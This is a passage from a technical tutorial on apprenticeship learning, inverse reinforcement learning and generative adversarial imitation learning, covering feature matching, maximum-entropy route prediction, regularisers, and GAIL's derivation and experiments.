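2. Find the policy with the highest return for these weights and compute its feature expectations.
3. Draw a line from $\bar\mu$ to the new policy's feature expectations, and move $\bar\mu$ to the point on it nearest the expert's.
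4. Stop if the remaining distance is at most $\varepsilon$; otherwise go back to step 1.

The running point corresponds to a *mixed policy*, which at the start of a run picks one of the policies found so far at random and follows it to the end. A second version of the algorithm chooses the weights under which the expert beats every earlier policy by the widest margin. This is the same optimisation a support vector machine solves to separate two sets of points.

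If the robot starts by choosing its actions with coin tosses, the first weights are the same as the first gradient step in the previous section. The best policy under these weights always leaves the hall and always stays in the kitchen, as the expert does, so the algorithm stops after one round. The robot has learned the expert's behaviour but not the reward, because the ratio between the weights is still wrong.

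With $k$ features, each between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$$

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) recognised the procedure as the Frank–Wolfe method of 1956, which minimises a convex function over a polytope by solving a series of linear problems. The standard analysis of that method removes the logarithm. They also added "away steps", which reduce the probability of policies added by mistake in earlier rounds. With these steps, the number of rounds grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but the rate depends on the shape of the polytope, and they could not bound this dependence using the properties of the decision problem.

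The guarantee from the first section, that close feature expectations mean close returns, takes two lines to prove. If $\lVert\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi)\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$, then for every allowed $w$

$$\begin{aligned}\bigl|J(\pi_E,r_w)-J(\pi,r_w)\bigr| &= \bigl|w\cdot[\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi)]\bigr| \\ &\le \lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi)\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon\end{aligned}$$

In practice the learner has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from recordings. Abbeel and Ng showed that $\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ recordings are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. For their grid with 64 features and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives about 100,000 recordings to come within 10 of the expert's return with 95% confidence, when the maximum return is 100. In their experiment, a handful of recordings brought the learner close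 to the expert, while three methods that copied actions either needed many more or never came as close.

Their driving simulator put a car on a three-lane highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. The car could steer into any lane or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the authors demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the authors picked a policy by looking at the results. For three of the styles, the table lists the demonstrator's shares of time, followed by the learner's.

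| Style | In collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Learned weight on collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | +0.234 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.060 / 0.054 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | +0.009 |

The learner reproduced each style recognisably, though its lane use for the nasty driver differed considerably from the demonstration. Nobody had written down a true reward for these styles, so the learner's and expert's returns could not be compared. The learned reward weights mostly make sense, but we shouldn't read them as the driver's preferences. For example, the middle-lane driver was indifferent to collisions, but the learned reward slightly favours them.

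### Weights on a simplex, and flawed experts

The inequality above bounds the gap in both directions, so a learner that matches a bad driver's feature expectations drives as badly as that driver. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the upper limit on the learner's performance relative to the expert by requiring the weights to lie in a *simplex*, meaning that they are non-negative and sum to one. The designer must therefore define every feature so that more of it is never worse, for example "no collision" instead of "collision".

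Under these weights, the reward that most favours the expert puts everything on the feature where the policy falls furthest short. Doing better than the expert on a feature costs the policy nothing. Syed and Schapire look for the policy with the largest guaranteed surplus,

$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_{w}\ w\cdot\bigl[\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\bigr]$$

This is never negative, because the learner could always copy the expert. It is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature at once.

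Suppose the robot can learn only from the coin-tosser. The features are "in the kitchen" and "does not attempt a move", and the coin-tosser scores 1.88 and 2.5 on them. The policy with the best guarantee cleans properly in seven runs out of eight and sits in the hall in the eighth. It beats the coin-tosser by 1.41 on both features, and its return under the true reward is 3.06, compared with 1.38 for a learner that matches the demonstrations. It falls short of the 3.5 that a good robot earns because the learner has no information about how much the battery matters. If a move reduced the return by more than three steps in the kitchen add to it, staying in the hall would be the right thing to do.

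The algorithm multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how the current policy compares with the expert on that feature, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. In logarithms, with step size $\eta$, this is

$$\log w_i \leftarrow \log w_i + \eta\,\bigl[\mu_i(\pi_E)-\mu_i(\pi)\bigr] + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for all features and is used only for rescaling. The learning signal is again the difference between expert and policy, applied here to the logarithms of the weights. The number of rounds grows with $\log k$, while Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with $k\log k$.

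Syed and Schapire compared the two algorithms in a driving simulator with three features, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and didn't care about collisions, hitting 1.1 cars per second. The projection algorithm's policy had exactly the same collision rate, while the policy from their algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A deliberately bad demonstrator drove slowly, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection algorithm's policy matched those figures, while the policy from their algorithm drove at medium speed and had no collisions or off-road events.

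The algorithm gave the same result with no demonstrations, so the improvement over the bad driver came from the signs of the features, which the designer had supplied. If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Any surplus on one is then a shortfall on the other, so $v^*$ drops to zero and the algorithm goes back to matching the expert.

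Demonstrators also vary, so a learner that beats their average may still do worse than the best of them. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) compares the learner's run with each demonstration separately. Its features measure costs, such as a lunar lander's distance from the landing pad and its rate of rotation. The method penalises the learner for every cost on which it doesn't beat a demonstration by a set margin. Demonstrations that the learner already beats by that margin stop contributing to the penalty, so the best ones come to guide the training. If the penalty against a demonstration reaches zero, the learner's run is at least as good as that demonstration under every non-negative weighting of the costs. The method trains the policy directly on this penalty and has no reward model, but it relies on known signs, as Syed and Schapire's does.

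### Entropy in place of a bound: the taxi experiment

Ziebart and colleagues put no bound on the weights and relied on entropy to limit them. They also addressed an ambiguity in feature matching. When a demonstrator is not optimal, a learner that uses only optimal policies has to mix several of them to match the feature expectations. Many mixtures match them, and Abbeel and Ng's method has no principle for choosing one, whereas the entropy rule selects a single randomised policy.

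They tested the idea on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. The road network had over 300,000 states, each a road segment, and 900,000 actions, each a possible transition at an intersection. The reward had 22 features, which counted the miles on each type of road and the turns of each kind. They discarded trips that were too short, circular or noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips, giving each model the start and the destination.

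| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips matched over at least 90% of the distance | Average log-probability of a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-based | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum-margin model requires a reward under which the drivers' routes beat every alternative by a clear margin, but real drivers are too inconsistent for such a reward to exist. The action-based model makes a separate random choice at each junction, weighting each turn by the value of the best route that follows. If two of three equally good routes share their first turn, it assigns them a probability of a quarter each and the third route a half, whereas the entropy model assigns each a third. The entropy model's lead in log-probability means that it assigned the drivers'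 actual routes nearly three times the probability, on a geometric average.

Google later ran the same comparison on a far larger network. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) covers a road graph of 200 million states and counts a prediction as correct only if the whole route matches. For driving in a set of metropolitan areas, with linear rewards, the entropy and action-based models both scored 45.2%, and maximum margin scored 42.4%. Replacing the linear reward with a neural network plus a sparse linear term raised the scores to 50.1% for the entropy model, 49.9% for the action-based model and 46.8% for maximum margin. Maximum margin was again the weakest of the three, as in Pittsburgh, but the entropy model's advantage over the action-based one almost disappeared. Allowing a richer set of rewards affected accuracy more than the choice between those two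 models. The global system, which combines randomised choices near the demonstrated route with ordinary shortest-path search beyond it, improved route accuracy for drivers by 15.9%.

### When the true reward is outside the class

The guarantee covers only rewards that the features can express. Suppose the true reward is $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$ plus a remainder whose size never exceeds $\eta$. The remainder can shift any policy's return by up to $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, so the gap between expert and learner can grow from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + 2\eta/(1-\gamma)$. Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the gap can grow by up to $200\eta$.

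The loss is much larger when the learner lacks a feature that matters. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives the example of a corridor of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The expert walks to the right-hand end and shuttles between the last two cells. The learner can only detect whether it is in the middle cell. A policy that walks to the left-hand end and shuttles there has the same feature expectations, so the learner may settle on it and earn the negative of the expert's return. The learner can't distinguish the two policies from further demonstrations of the same behaviour. In the worst case, it would do better with a less skilled expert who shuttles between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, because the mirror image of that policy has a less negative return.

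They measure the danger by the *teaching risk* $\rho$. If the true weight vector has length one, $\rho$ is the length of the part of it that the learner's features cannot represent. When the learner matches the expert in its own features to within $\varepsilon$, the gap in true return is less than

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} + \rho\, D$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest factor by which the learner's features scale the differences they can detect, and $D$ is the greatest distance between the true feature expectations of any two policies. In the corridor $\rho$ is 1, the highest possible value. In tests on random grids, learners often performed well even at high risk, so the bound is pessimistic. Computing $\rho$ also requires the true weights, which a teacher may know but a learner does not.

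A designer worried about missing features can add more of them, but then the recordings must contain enough data to estimate more averages accurately, and the policy has to match the expert in more respects, including ones irrelevant to the task.

### A game between a reward player and a policy player

The methods with bounded weights are ways of playing one game. A *reward player* picks a reward from the allowed set $\mathcal{R}$ to make the expert look as good as possible compared with the policy, and a *policy player* picks a policy to close the gap:

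$$\min_\pi \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)$$

*Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) treats the ball and the simplex as alternative choices of $\mathcal{R}$ in this objective. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) makes explicit how the choice of $\mathcal{R}$ relates to distances. If we measure the mismatch between occupancy measures with a norm, the allowed rewards are the unit ball of its *dual norm*, which gives the tightest bound on the inner product. The 2-norm is its own dual, so measuring mismatch with it gives rewards in the 2-norm unit ball. Measuring mismatch by the largest single difference gives rewards whose absolute values sum to at most one.

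The game also yields a short proof that these algorithms work. Let the reward player choose weights $w_t$ in round $t$, and let the policy player answer with the best policy for them, whose feature expectations are $\mu_t$. The expert cannot beat the best policy, so $w_t\cdot[\mu(\pi_E)-\mu_t]\le 0$ in every round. The reward player's *regret* $R_T$ is the extra score it would have had over $T$ rounds from the best fixed weights in hindsight. Therefore

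$$\max_w \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T w\cdot\bigl[\mu(\pi_E)-\mu_t\bigr] = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T w_t\cdot\bigl[\mu(\pi_E)-\mu_t\bigr] + \frac{R_T}{T} \le \frac{R_T}{T}$$

The left side is the worst shortfall, over all allowed rewards, of a mixed policy that picks one of the $T$ policies with equal probability. Under Syed and Schapire's update, the average regret shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k / T}$, which gives their bound on the number of rounds. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) covers a policy player that improves its policy only a little in each round. The total error then consists of the two players' regrets and the sampling error from a finite set of demonstrations.

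The proof covers only the mixture of policies, not a policy trained on the final weights. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but matching an expert may require randomising. In the example with the coin-tossing demonstrator, the worst-case weights make the penalty for a move equal to the reward from three steps in the kitchen. Cleaning and sitting in the hall then have equal returns, so a robot trained on those weights alone might never leave the hall. The entropy bonus avoids this problem because it gives each reward a single soft-optimal policy.

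In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) let the reward come from a general class $\mathcal{R}$ of functions with values between −1 and 1, which need not be linear in a short list of features. They call the average of such a function over a policy's behaviour a *moment*, so feature expectations are one example. If the class contains the true reward, and no function in it separates expert from policy by more than $\varepsilon$ per step on average, the gap in return over $T$ steps is at most of order $\varepsilon T$. For methods that use only the expert's recordings, such as behavioural cloning, the bound is of order $\varepsilon T^2$. Swamy and colleagues construct problems that attain each rate. Their class contains the negative of every function in it, so it assumes no knowledge of signs, and the guarantee is again to do about as well as the expert.

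The linear bound assumes a given $\varepsilon$, but a small $\varepsilon$ can be hard to reach. If one wrong action makes the policy fail for the rest of the run, keeping the moments close may require an error rate per decision that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. Matching rewards can also require more search than copying the expert's actions. Swamy and colleagues describe a tree-shaped task in which every action leads to a new state. With 4 actions and 20 steps, there are about a trillion possible runs, and a learner that matches rewards may have to search among all of them. A learner that copies the expert's choice at each step along the recorded path compares only 80 options.

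## Generative adversarial imitation learning

The early algorithms need a designer to choose the reward's features, and they solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round. In 2016, Ho and Ermon removed both requirements. Their method, GAIL, takes its reward from a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the policy. Each round, GAIL updates the policy by one small step instead of training it fully. Ho and Ermon arrived at the classifier by asking which policy results from inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning, and whether that policy could be found more directly.

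### Small policy steps with linear rewards

The small steps came first. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, kept the linear rewards of the early algorithms but let a neural network with parameters $u$ choose the actions. They trained the network to shrink the expert's largest lead,

$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert_2\le 1}\ w\cdot\bigl[\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi_u)\bigr]$$

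By the envelope theorem, we can ignore how the best weights change with the policy, so the gradient of the lead is minus the gradient of the policy's return under those weights. That is an ordinary reinforcement learning gradient:

$$\nabla_u J(\pi_u,r)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\nabla_u\log\pi_u(a_t\mid s_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the policy's discounted reward from that action onwards, without any entropy term. A step along this gradient shifts probability towards actions that were followed by more reward.

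Their simplest algorithm, IM-REINFORCE, runs the current policy, sets the weights to the rescaled difference in feature expectations, and moves $u$ along the estimated gradient. The gradient estimates are so noisy that the algorithm learns slowly or even diverges. A second version, IM-TRPO, therefore uses *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), which limits how far the action probabilities may move in one step, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the visited states. The best weights change as the policy moves within that limit, so IM-TRPO keeps recomputing them. This requires no new runs, because IM-TRPO can estimate the new feature expectations by reweighting the recorded actions by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose them. In one test, an iteration took 8 to 9 seconds, the same as plain TRPO with a known reward.

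The method guarantees only a local optimum. On random grids of 64 by 64 cells, IM-REINFORCE still achieved at least 98% of the performance of Syed, Bowling and Schapire's linear programme, which finds the global optimum. On a grid with 65,536 states, IM-REINFORCE took about four minutes, while the linear programme took ten on average. Ho and colleagues also ran IM-TRPO in a highway simulator with 610 inputs, most of them distances to other cars and to the edges of the road. They judged the driving close to the human demonstrations. That seems generous for the evasive style, one of three tested, in which the human averaged 149.5 km/h and the imitation 110.4.

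A designer still had to supply the features. The paper ends by suggesting that exact imitation would be possible with a reward class large enough to distinguish any two occupancy measures.

### The distance behind inverse reinforcement learning

With so large a class, something has to stop the reward from fitting every accident of a finite set of recordings. Ho and Ermon allow any function of state and action as a reward and add a *regulariser* $\psi(r)$, a convex function that charges more for some rewards than for others. Inverse reinforcement learning then solves

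$$\min_r\ \psi(r)+\max_\pi\bigl[J(\pi,r)+H(\pi)\bigr]-J(\pi_E,r)$$

Their main result uses the *convex conjugate* of the regulariser, which takes a table $x$ with one entry per state-action pair and returns

$$\psi^*(x)=\sup_r\left[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\right]$$

If $x$ is the difference $\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi$, the sum is the expert's return minus the policy's. The conjugate is the largest value, over all rewards, of this difference in return minus the penalty on the reward. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared rewards, the best reward is $x$ itself, and the conjugate is half the sum of the squared entries of $x$. For the coin-tossing robot, this reward is the table of differences from the first section, with 2.81 for staying in the kitchen, and the conjugate is 5.66.

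Now train a policy, with the entropy bonus, on the reward that inverse reinforcement learning returns. Ho and Ermon proved that the result is the policy that solves

$$\min_\pi\ \psi^*(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi)-H(\pi)$$

The reward no longer appears in the problem, which is now to find a fairly random policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The regulariser determines how closeness is measured.

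The proof treats both halves of the procedure as a search for one saddle point. Write the objective in terms of occupancy measures:

$$\Lambda_\psi(\rho,r)=H(\rho)+\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\bigl[\rho(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\bigr]+\psi(r)$$

Inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward $r$ that minimises $\max_\rho \Lambda_\psi$. The function $\Lambda_\psi$ is strictly concave in $\rho$ for fixed $r$ and convex in $r$ for fixed $\rho$. The valid occupancy measures form a closed, bounded, convex set, so swapping the minimum and maximum does not change the value. The reward from inverse reinforcement learning and the occupancy measure that solves the swapped problem therefore form a saddle point. Reinforcement learning on that reward maximises $\Lambda_\psi$ over $\rho$, and strict concavity allows only one maximiser, so it finds the same occupancy measure. In the swapped problem, the inner minimum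 over $r$ equals $H(\rho)-\psi^*(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho)$ by the definition of the conjugate.

The theorem assumes that a best reward exists. With no regulariser and a deterministic expert, such as the one in the flat, no finite reward is best.

An occupancy measure also doesn't determine what the policy does in states it never visits, which matters more when other agents are present. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives a two-player game in which the learners match the experts' occupancy measure exactly, yet one player can gain an amount proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating. The deviation leads to states that the recordings don't cover, where the other learner's behaviour is arbitrary.

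### What different regularisers give

A constant regulariser penalises every reward function equally. If the occupancy measures differ at any state-action pair, a reward of large enough magnitude at that pair can make the expert's expected return exceed the policy's by any amount, so the conjugate is infinite unless the measures match exactly. This is the matching problem whose Lagrange multipliers were the rewards. Ho and Ermon consider it useless in a large environment. A finite set of recordings misses most state-action pairs, and exact matching would forbid the policy from visiting any of the missing pairs. Exact matching also imposes one constraint per pair.

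A regulariser can be zero inside a chosen class of rewards and infinite outside it. Its conjugate is then the largest gap between the expert's expected reward and the policy's for any reward in the class. For linear rewards with weights in the unit ball, this is the distance between feature expectations that Abbeel and Ng minimise. For weights on the simplex, it is the objective of Syed and Schapire. Ho and Ermon use this to explain why such methods can fail to imitate the expert. The methods encode the expert's behaviour as a reward in the class and then decode that reward into a policy, but the encoding loses the behaviour if no reward in the class explains it.

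A penalty on rewards can also encode a designer's prior knowledge. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) extended the theory to several agents and added an infinite penalty for rewards that violate a known relation, such as cooperating agents sharing one reward. In one test, two-legged walkers learned from ten demonstrations on flat ground with heavier loads, then had to carry a plank over bumpy ground. Walkers trained by behavioural cloning failed 39.8% of the time, and those trained with a shared discriminator reward failed 26.2%.

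GAIL's own regulariser permits any reward that is positive everywhere. Converted from costs to rewards, it is

$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}(r)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\Bigl[r(s,a)-\log\bigl(1-e^{-r(s,a)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

and it is infinite if any reward is zero or negative. The charge averages over the expert's own behaviour, so it adapts to the demonstrations. The bracket is smallest at $r=\log 2\approx 0.69$. It rises steeply as the reward of an expert pair approaches zero, and for large rewards it grows about as fast as the reward itself.

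This odd-looking formula turns the conjugate into a classification problem. Subtract the charge from the expert's lead. The term $r$ in the bracket cancels the expert's return, which leaves

$$\sum_{s,a}\Bigl[\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log\bigl(1-e^{-r(s,a)}\bigr)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)\Bigr]$$

Now define $D=1-e^{-r}$, a number between 0 and 1, so that $r=-\log(1-D)$. The conjugate becomes

$$\psi^*_{\mathrm{GA}}(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi)=\sup_{D}\ \sum_{s,a}\Bigl[\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\bigl(1-D(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

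This is the log-likelihood of a classifier that assigns probability $D$ to a sample being from the expert. Finding the reward that maximises the difference between the expert's and the policy's expected reward, minus the penalty, is the same as training that classifier.

We can find the best $D$ one pair at a time by setting a derivative to zero:

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

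Its *logit*, the score before the sigmoid function converts it to a probability, is $\log D^*-\log(1-D^*)$, which equals the logarithm of the density ratio $\rho_{\pi_E}/\rho_\pi$. For the coin-tossing robot, $D^*$ is 0.8 for staying in the kitchen, 0.44 for moving out of the hall, and zero for the two pairs that the expert never visits. The corresponding rewards are 1.61, 0.59 and zero.

Substituting $D^*$ back gives the distance between the two occupancy measures. If we rescale both to sum to one, the maximum is $2\,\mathrm{JS}-\log 4$, as *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) also finds in its version of the problem. JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the average of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences from the expert's and the policy's distributions to the midpoint between them. It is zero when the distributions are equal and $\log 2$ when they do not overlap. For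 the robot's coin-tossing policy, it is 0.27. Because the divergence has an upper limit, a policy that visits a pair missing from the recordings incurs a finite penalty, whereas the constant regulariser makes that penalty infinite.

Ho and Ermon show that the logistic loss can be replaced with any other strictly decreasing convex classification loss. Each yields a regulariser in the same way and gives a measure of mismatch that depends on the density ratio.

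### The algorithm

In practice one neural network represents the policy and another, with parameters $\theta$, represents the discriminator. GAIL looks for a saddle point of

$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\bigl[\log D(s,a)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\log(1-D(s,a))\bigr]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

where each expectation stands for a discounted sum along a run, and $\lambda\ge 0$ sets the weight of the entropy. It starts with the expert's trajectories and two randomly initialised networks, and each round has four steps.

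1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Take one gradient step on $\theta$ that raises the average of $\log D$ on the expert's samples plus the average of $\log(1-D)$ on the policy's samples.
3. Give every recorded state-action pair of the policy the reward $-\log(1-D)$, using the updated discriminator, and compute $Q$ for each action by adding up the discounted rewards that followed it.
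4. Take one TRPO step on the policy with these values of $Q$, plus $\lambda$ times the gradient of the causal entropy.

Steps 1 and 4 come from IM-TRPO. The main change is in step 2, where a gradient step on a network replaces the closed-form weights. If the discriminator were optimal in every round, step 4 would be a descent step on the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus the entropy term, by the envelope theorem. With one discriminator step per round, this is only approximately true.

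The policy steps must be small because the reward is valid only near the current policy. In the three-action example, the expert's frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the policy is uniform. The first action has the highest discriminator reward, so a policy trained to convergence on that reward would choose it every time. The best discriminator against this new policy would then give the other two actions unbounded rewards, because only the expert chooses them.

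The name comes from *generative adversarial networks*, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 to produce realistic images. One network generates images while a classifier learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the generator adjusts until the classifier can no longer tell them apart. An image generator can learn from the classifier's derivative with respect to each pixel, but an imitation learner usually can't differentiate through its environment, so it treats the classifier's output as a reward and uses reinforcement learning.

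Accounts of GAIL disagree about this reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) and the blog post *A Discussion on GAN-based IRL Methods* give it as $\log D$, where $D$ is the probability of "expert". The original paper uses a cost, the log of the probability of "policy", which becomes the reward $-\log(1-D)$ when negated. Both rewards rank single actions the same way, but $\log D$ is always negative and $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, which matters in tasks where a run can end early. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that the original form grows sharply as $D$ approaches one, which can destabilise training.

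### How the discriminator's gradient relates to the reward gradient

Let $f_\theta(s,a)$ be the logit, so that $D=1/(1+e^{-f_\theta})$. The derivative of $\log D$ with respect to the logit is $1-D$, and that of $\log(1-D)$ is $-D$. By the chain rule, the discriminator's parameters move along

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\bigl[(1-D)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[D\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta\bigr]$$

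If the logit $f_\theta$ is the reward model, the reward gradient is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\nabla_\theta f_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla_\theta f_\theta]$. The discriminator's gradient differs only in that it weights expert samples by $1-D$ and policy samples by $D$. Each weight is the probability the discriminator assigns to the wrong label, so an expert sample with $D=0.95$ has weight 0.05, while a policy sample with the same $D$ has weight 0.95. When the logit is zero everywhere, every weight is one half, and the discriminator's gradient is exactly half the reward gradient.

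In the three-action example with a uniform policy, the reward gradient is 0.367, −0.133 and −0.233. A discriminator with one free logit per action, all starting at zero, has the gradient 0.183, −0.067 and −0.117. After one step of size 1, with the policy still uniform, the discriminator's gradient shrinks to 0.136, −0.058 and −0.104. It reaches zero when the logits equal the log density ratios. The reward gradient does not shrink if the policy is fixed, so dual ascent relies on the policy's response to stop the reward from growing. In GAIL, the fading weights stop the growth even if the policy does not change, provided the policy sometimes takes the actions the expert takes.

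The comparison becomes tidier if we use the reward that the policy receives. Since $-\log(1-D)=\log(1+e^{f})$, that reward is a smoothed version of $\max(f,0)$ called *softplus*, as Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note in their comparison of reward formulas. Its gradient is $\nabla_\theta r_\theta=D\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta$, and substituting this gives

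$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\frac{1-D}{D}\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\nabla_\theta r_\theta\bigr]$$

The policy's term is now the same as in the reward gradient, so the regulariser changes only the expert's term. At $D=\tfrac12$ the factor on the expert's term is one, and the expression is the full reward gradient. The logit version has a "half" because the reward changes half as fast as the logit at that point. At the best discriminator the factor equals $\rho_\pi/\rho_{\pi_E}$, which reweights the expert's samples to match the policy's distribution, so the two terms cancel.

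*A Discussion on GAN-based IRL Methods* reaches the connection from the other direction. The logit equals $\log D-\log(1-D)$, so the expert's lead under a reward equal to the logit splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[f]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]=\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D)]\Bigr)-\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D]\Bigr)$$

The first bracket is the discriminator's objective. GAIL drops the second, which has the complementary weights, $D$ on expert samples and $1-D$ on policy samples, and so would keep changing the logit on samples that the discriminator already classifies correctly. The post derives this identity for a discriminator that contains the policy's own action probabilities, but it holds for any logit.

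Rawat and Rust report a 2023 result by Kaji and colleagues that, with enough data, estimating a model by fooling a logistic discriminator is equivalent to matching a set of feature averages with the statistically best weights. The classifier selects the informative averages, which the designer had to choose in Abbeel and Ng's method. When the expert and policy nearly match, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is roughly one eighth of the sum, over state-action pairs, of the squared difference in frequency divided by the pair's average frequency. The same difference therefore counts for more on a rare pair than on a common one.

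### The reward at a match

The table compares the best discriminator against the uniform policy with the reward that dual ascent reaches at the end of training.

| Expert's frequency | Best $D$ | Logit | GAIL reward | Final reward from dual ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.677 | 0.742 | 1.131 | 1.066 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | −0.511 | 0.470 | −0.187 |
| 0.1 | 0.231 | −1.204 | 0.262 | −0.880 |

The logits differ from the dual-ascent rewards by the same constant, 0.324, in every row. Both are the logarithm of the expert's frequency plus a constant, because the policy's frequencies are all equal. At this stage, the discriminator already contains all the information about the expert's choices that dual ascent will eventually learn.

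The discriminator loses information about the expert's preferences as the policy improves. Its logit is $\log\pi_E(a)-\log\pi(a)$, which shrinks as the policy gets closer to the expert. When the two match, $D$ is one half for every action, every logit is zero and every reward is $\log 2\approx 0.693$. A new policy trained on this constant reward with an entropy bonus would choose its actions at random, whereas one trained on the frozen dual-ascent reward would reproduce the expert's choices. GAIL's own policy stays near the expert because the discriminator keeps training, so the next round's rewards would reflect any drift. At this point, only the policy's action probabilities encode the expert's preferences, and the next section describes a fix that builds those probabilities into the discriminator.

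This is consistent with the duality theorem, in which the final policy is soft-optimal for the final reward, because the theorem gives the entropy its full weight and the policy then doesn't match the expert. In the three-action problem with $\lambda=1$, the saddle point has action probabilities of 0.453, 0.298 and 0.249, closer to uniform than to the expert, and rewards of 0.934, 0.514 and 0.337, which still rank the actions. The final rewards in this problem are $\lambda\log\pi(a)$ plus a constant. Lowering $\lambda$ brings the policy closer to the expert and flattens the reward in the same proportion. At $\lambda=0$ the policy matches the expert exactly and the reward is constant. Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero in all but one of their tasks.

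A discriminator output close to one half does not prove that the policy matches the expert, since a discriminator that has learned little also outputs values near one half. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a game in which players hit a ball with a peg, reports a GAIL run that looked healthy by the usual measures but produced a policy that played badly. The loss was stable at about 0.68, just under the $\log 2$ expected from guessing, and the discriminator was right 55–60% of the time. Tests showed that the discriminator ranked situations perfectly by how close the peg was to the ball, a useful signal that the policy failed to use. The logits covered a narrow range, which is consistent with a weak reward. *KlaskTron-IL* ties the result to its configuration and does not present it as a basic limit of GAIL.

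### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic tasks with few inputs, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six used a physics simulator and ranged from a two-jointed arm called Reacher to a humanoid with 376 inputs and 17 motor outputs. They trained the experts with TRPO on each task's true reward and kept about 50 state-action pairs from each expert trajectory. The baselines were behavioural cloning and two versions of the method of Ho and colleagues with linear rewards, one with weights in the unit ball and the other with weights on the simplex. All the policies had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units. The table lists the average true return on each physics task with that task's smallest set of demonstrations.

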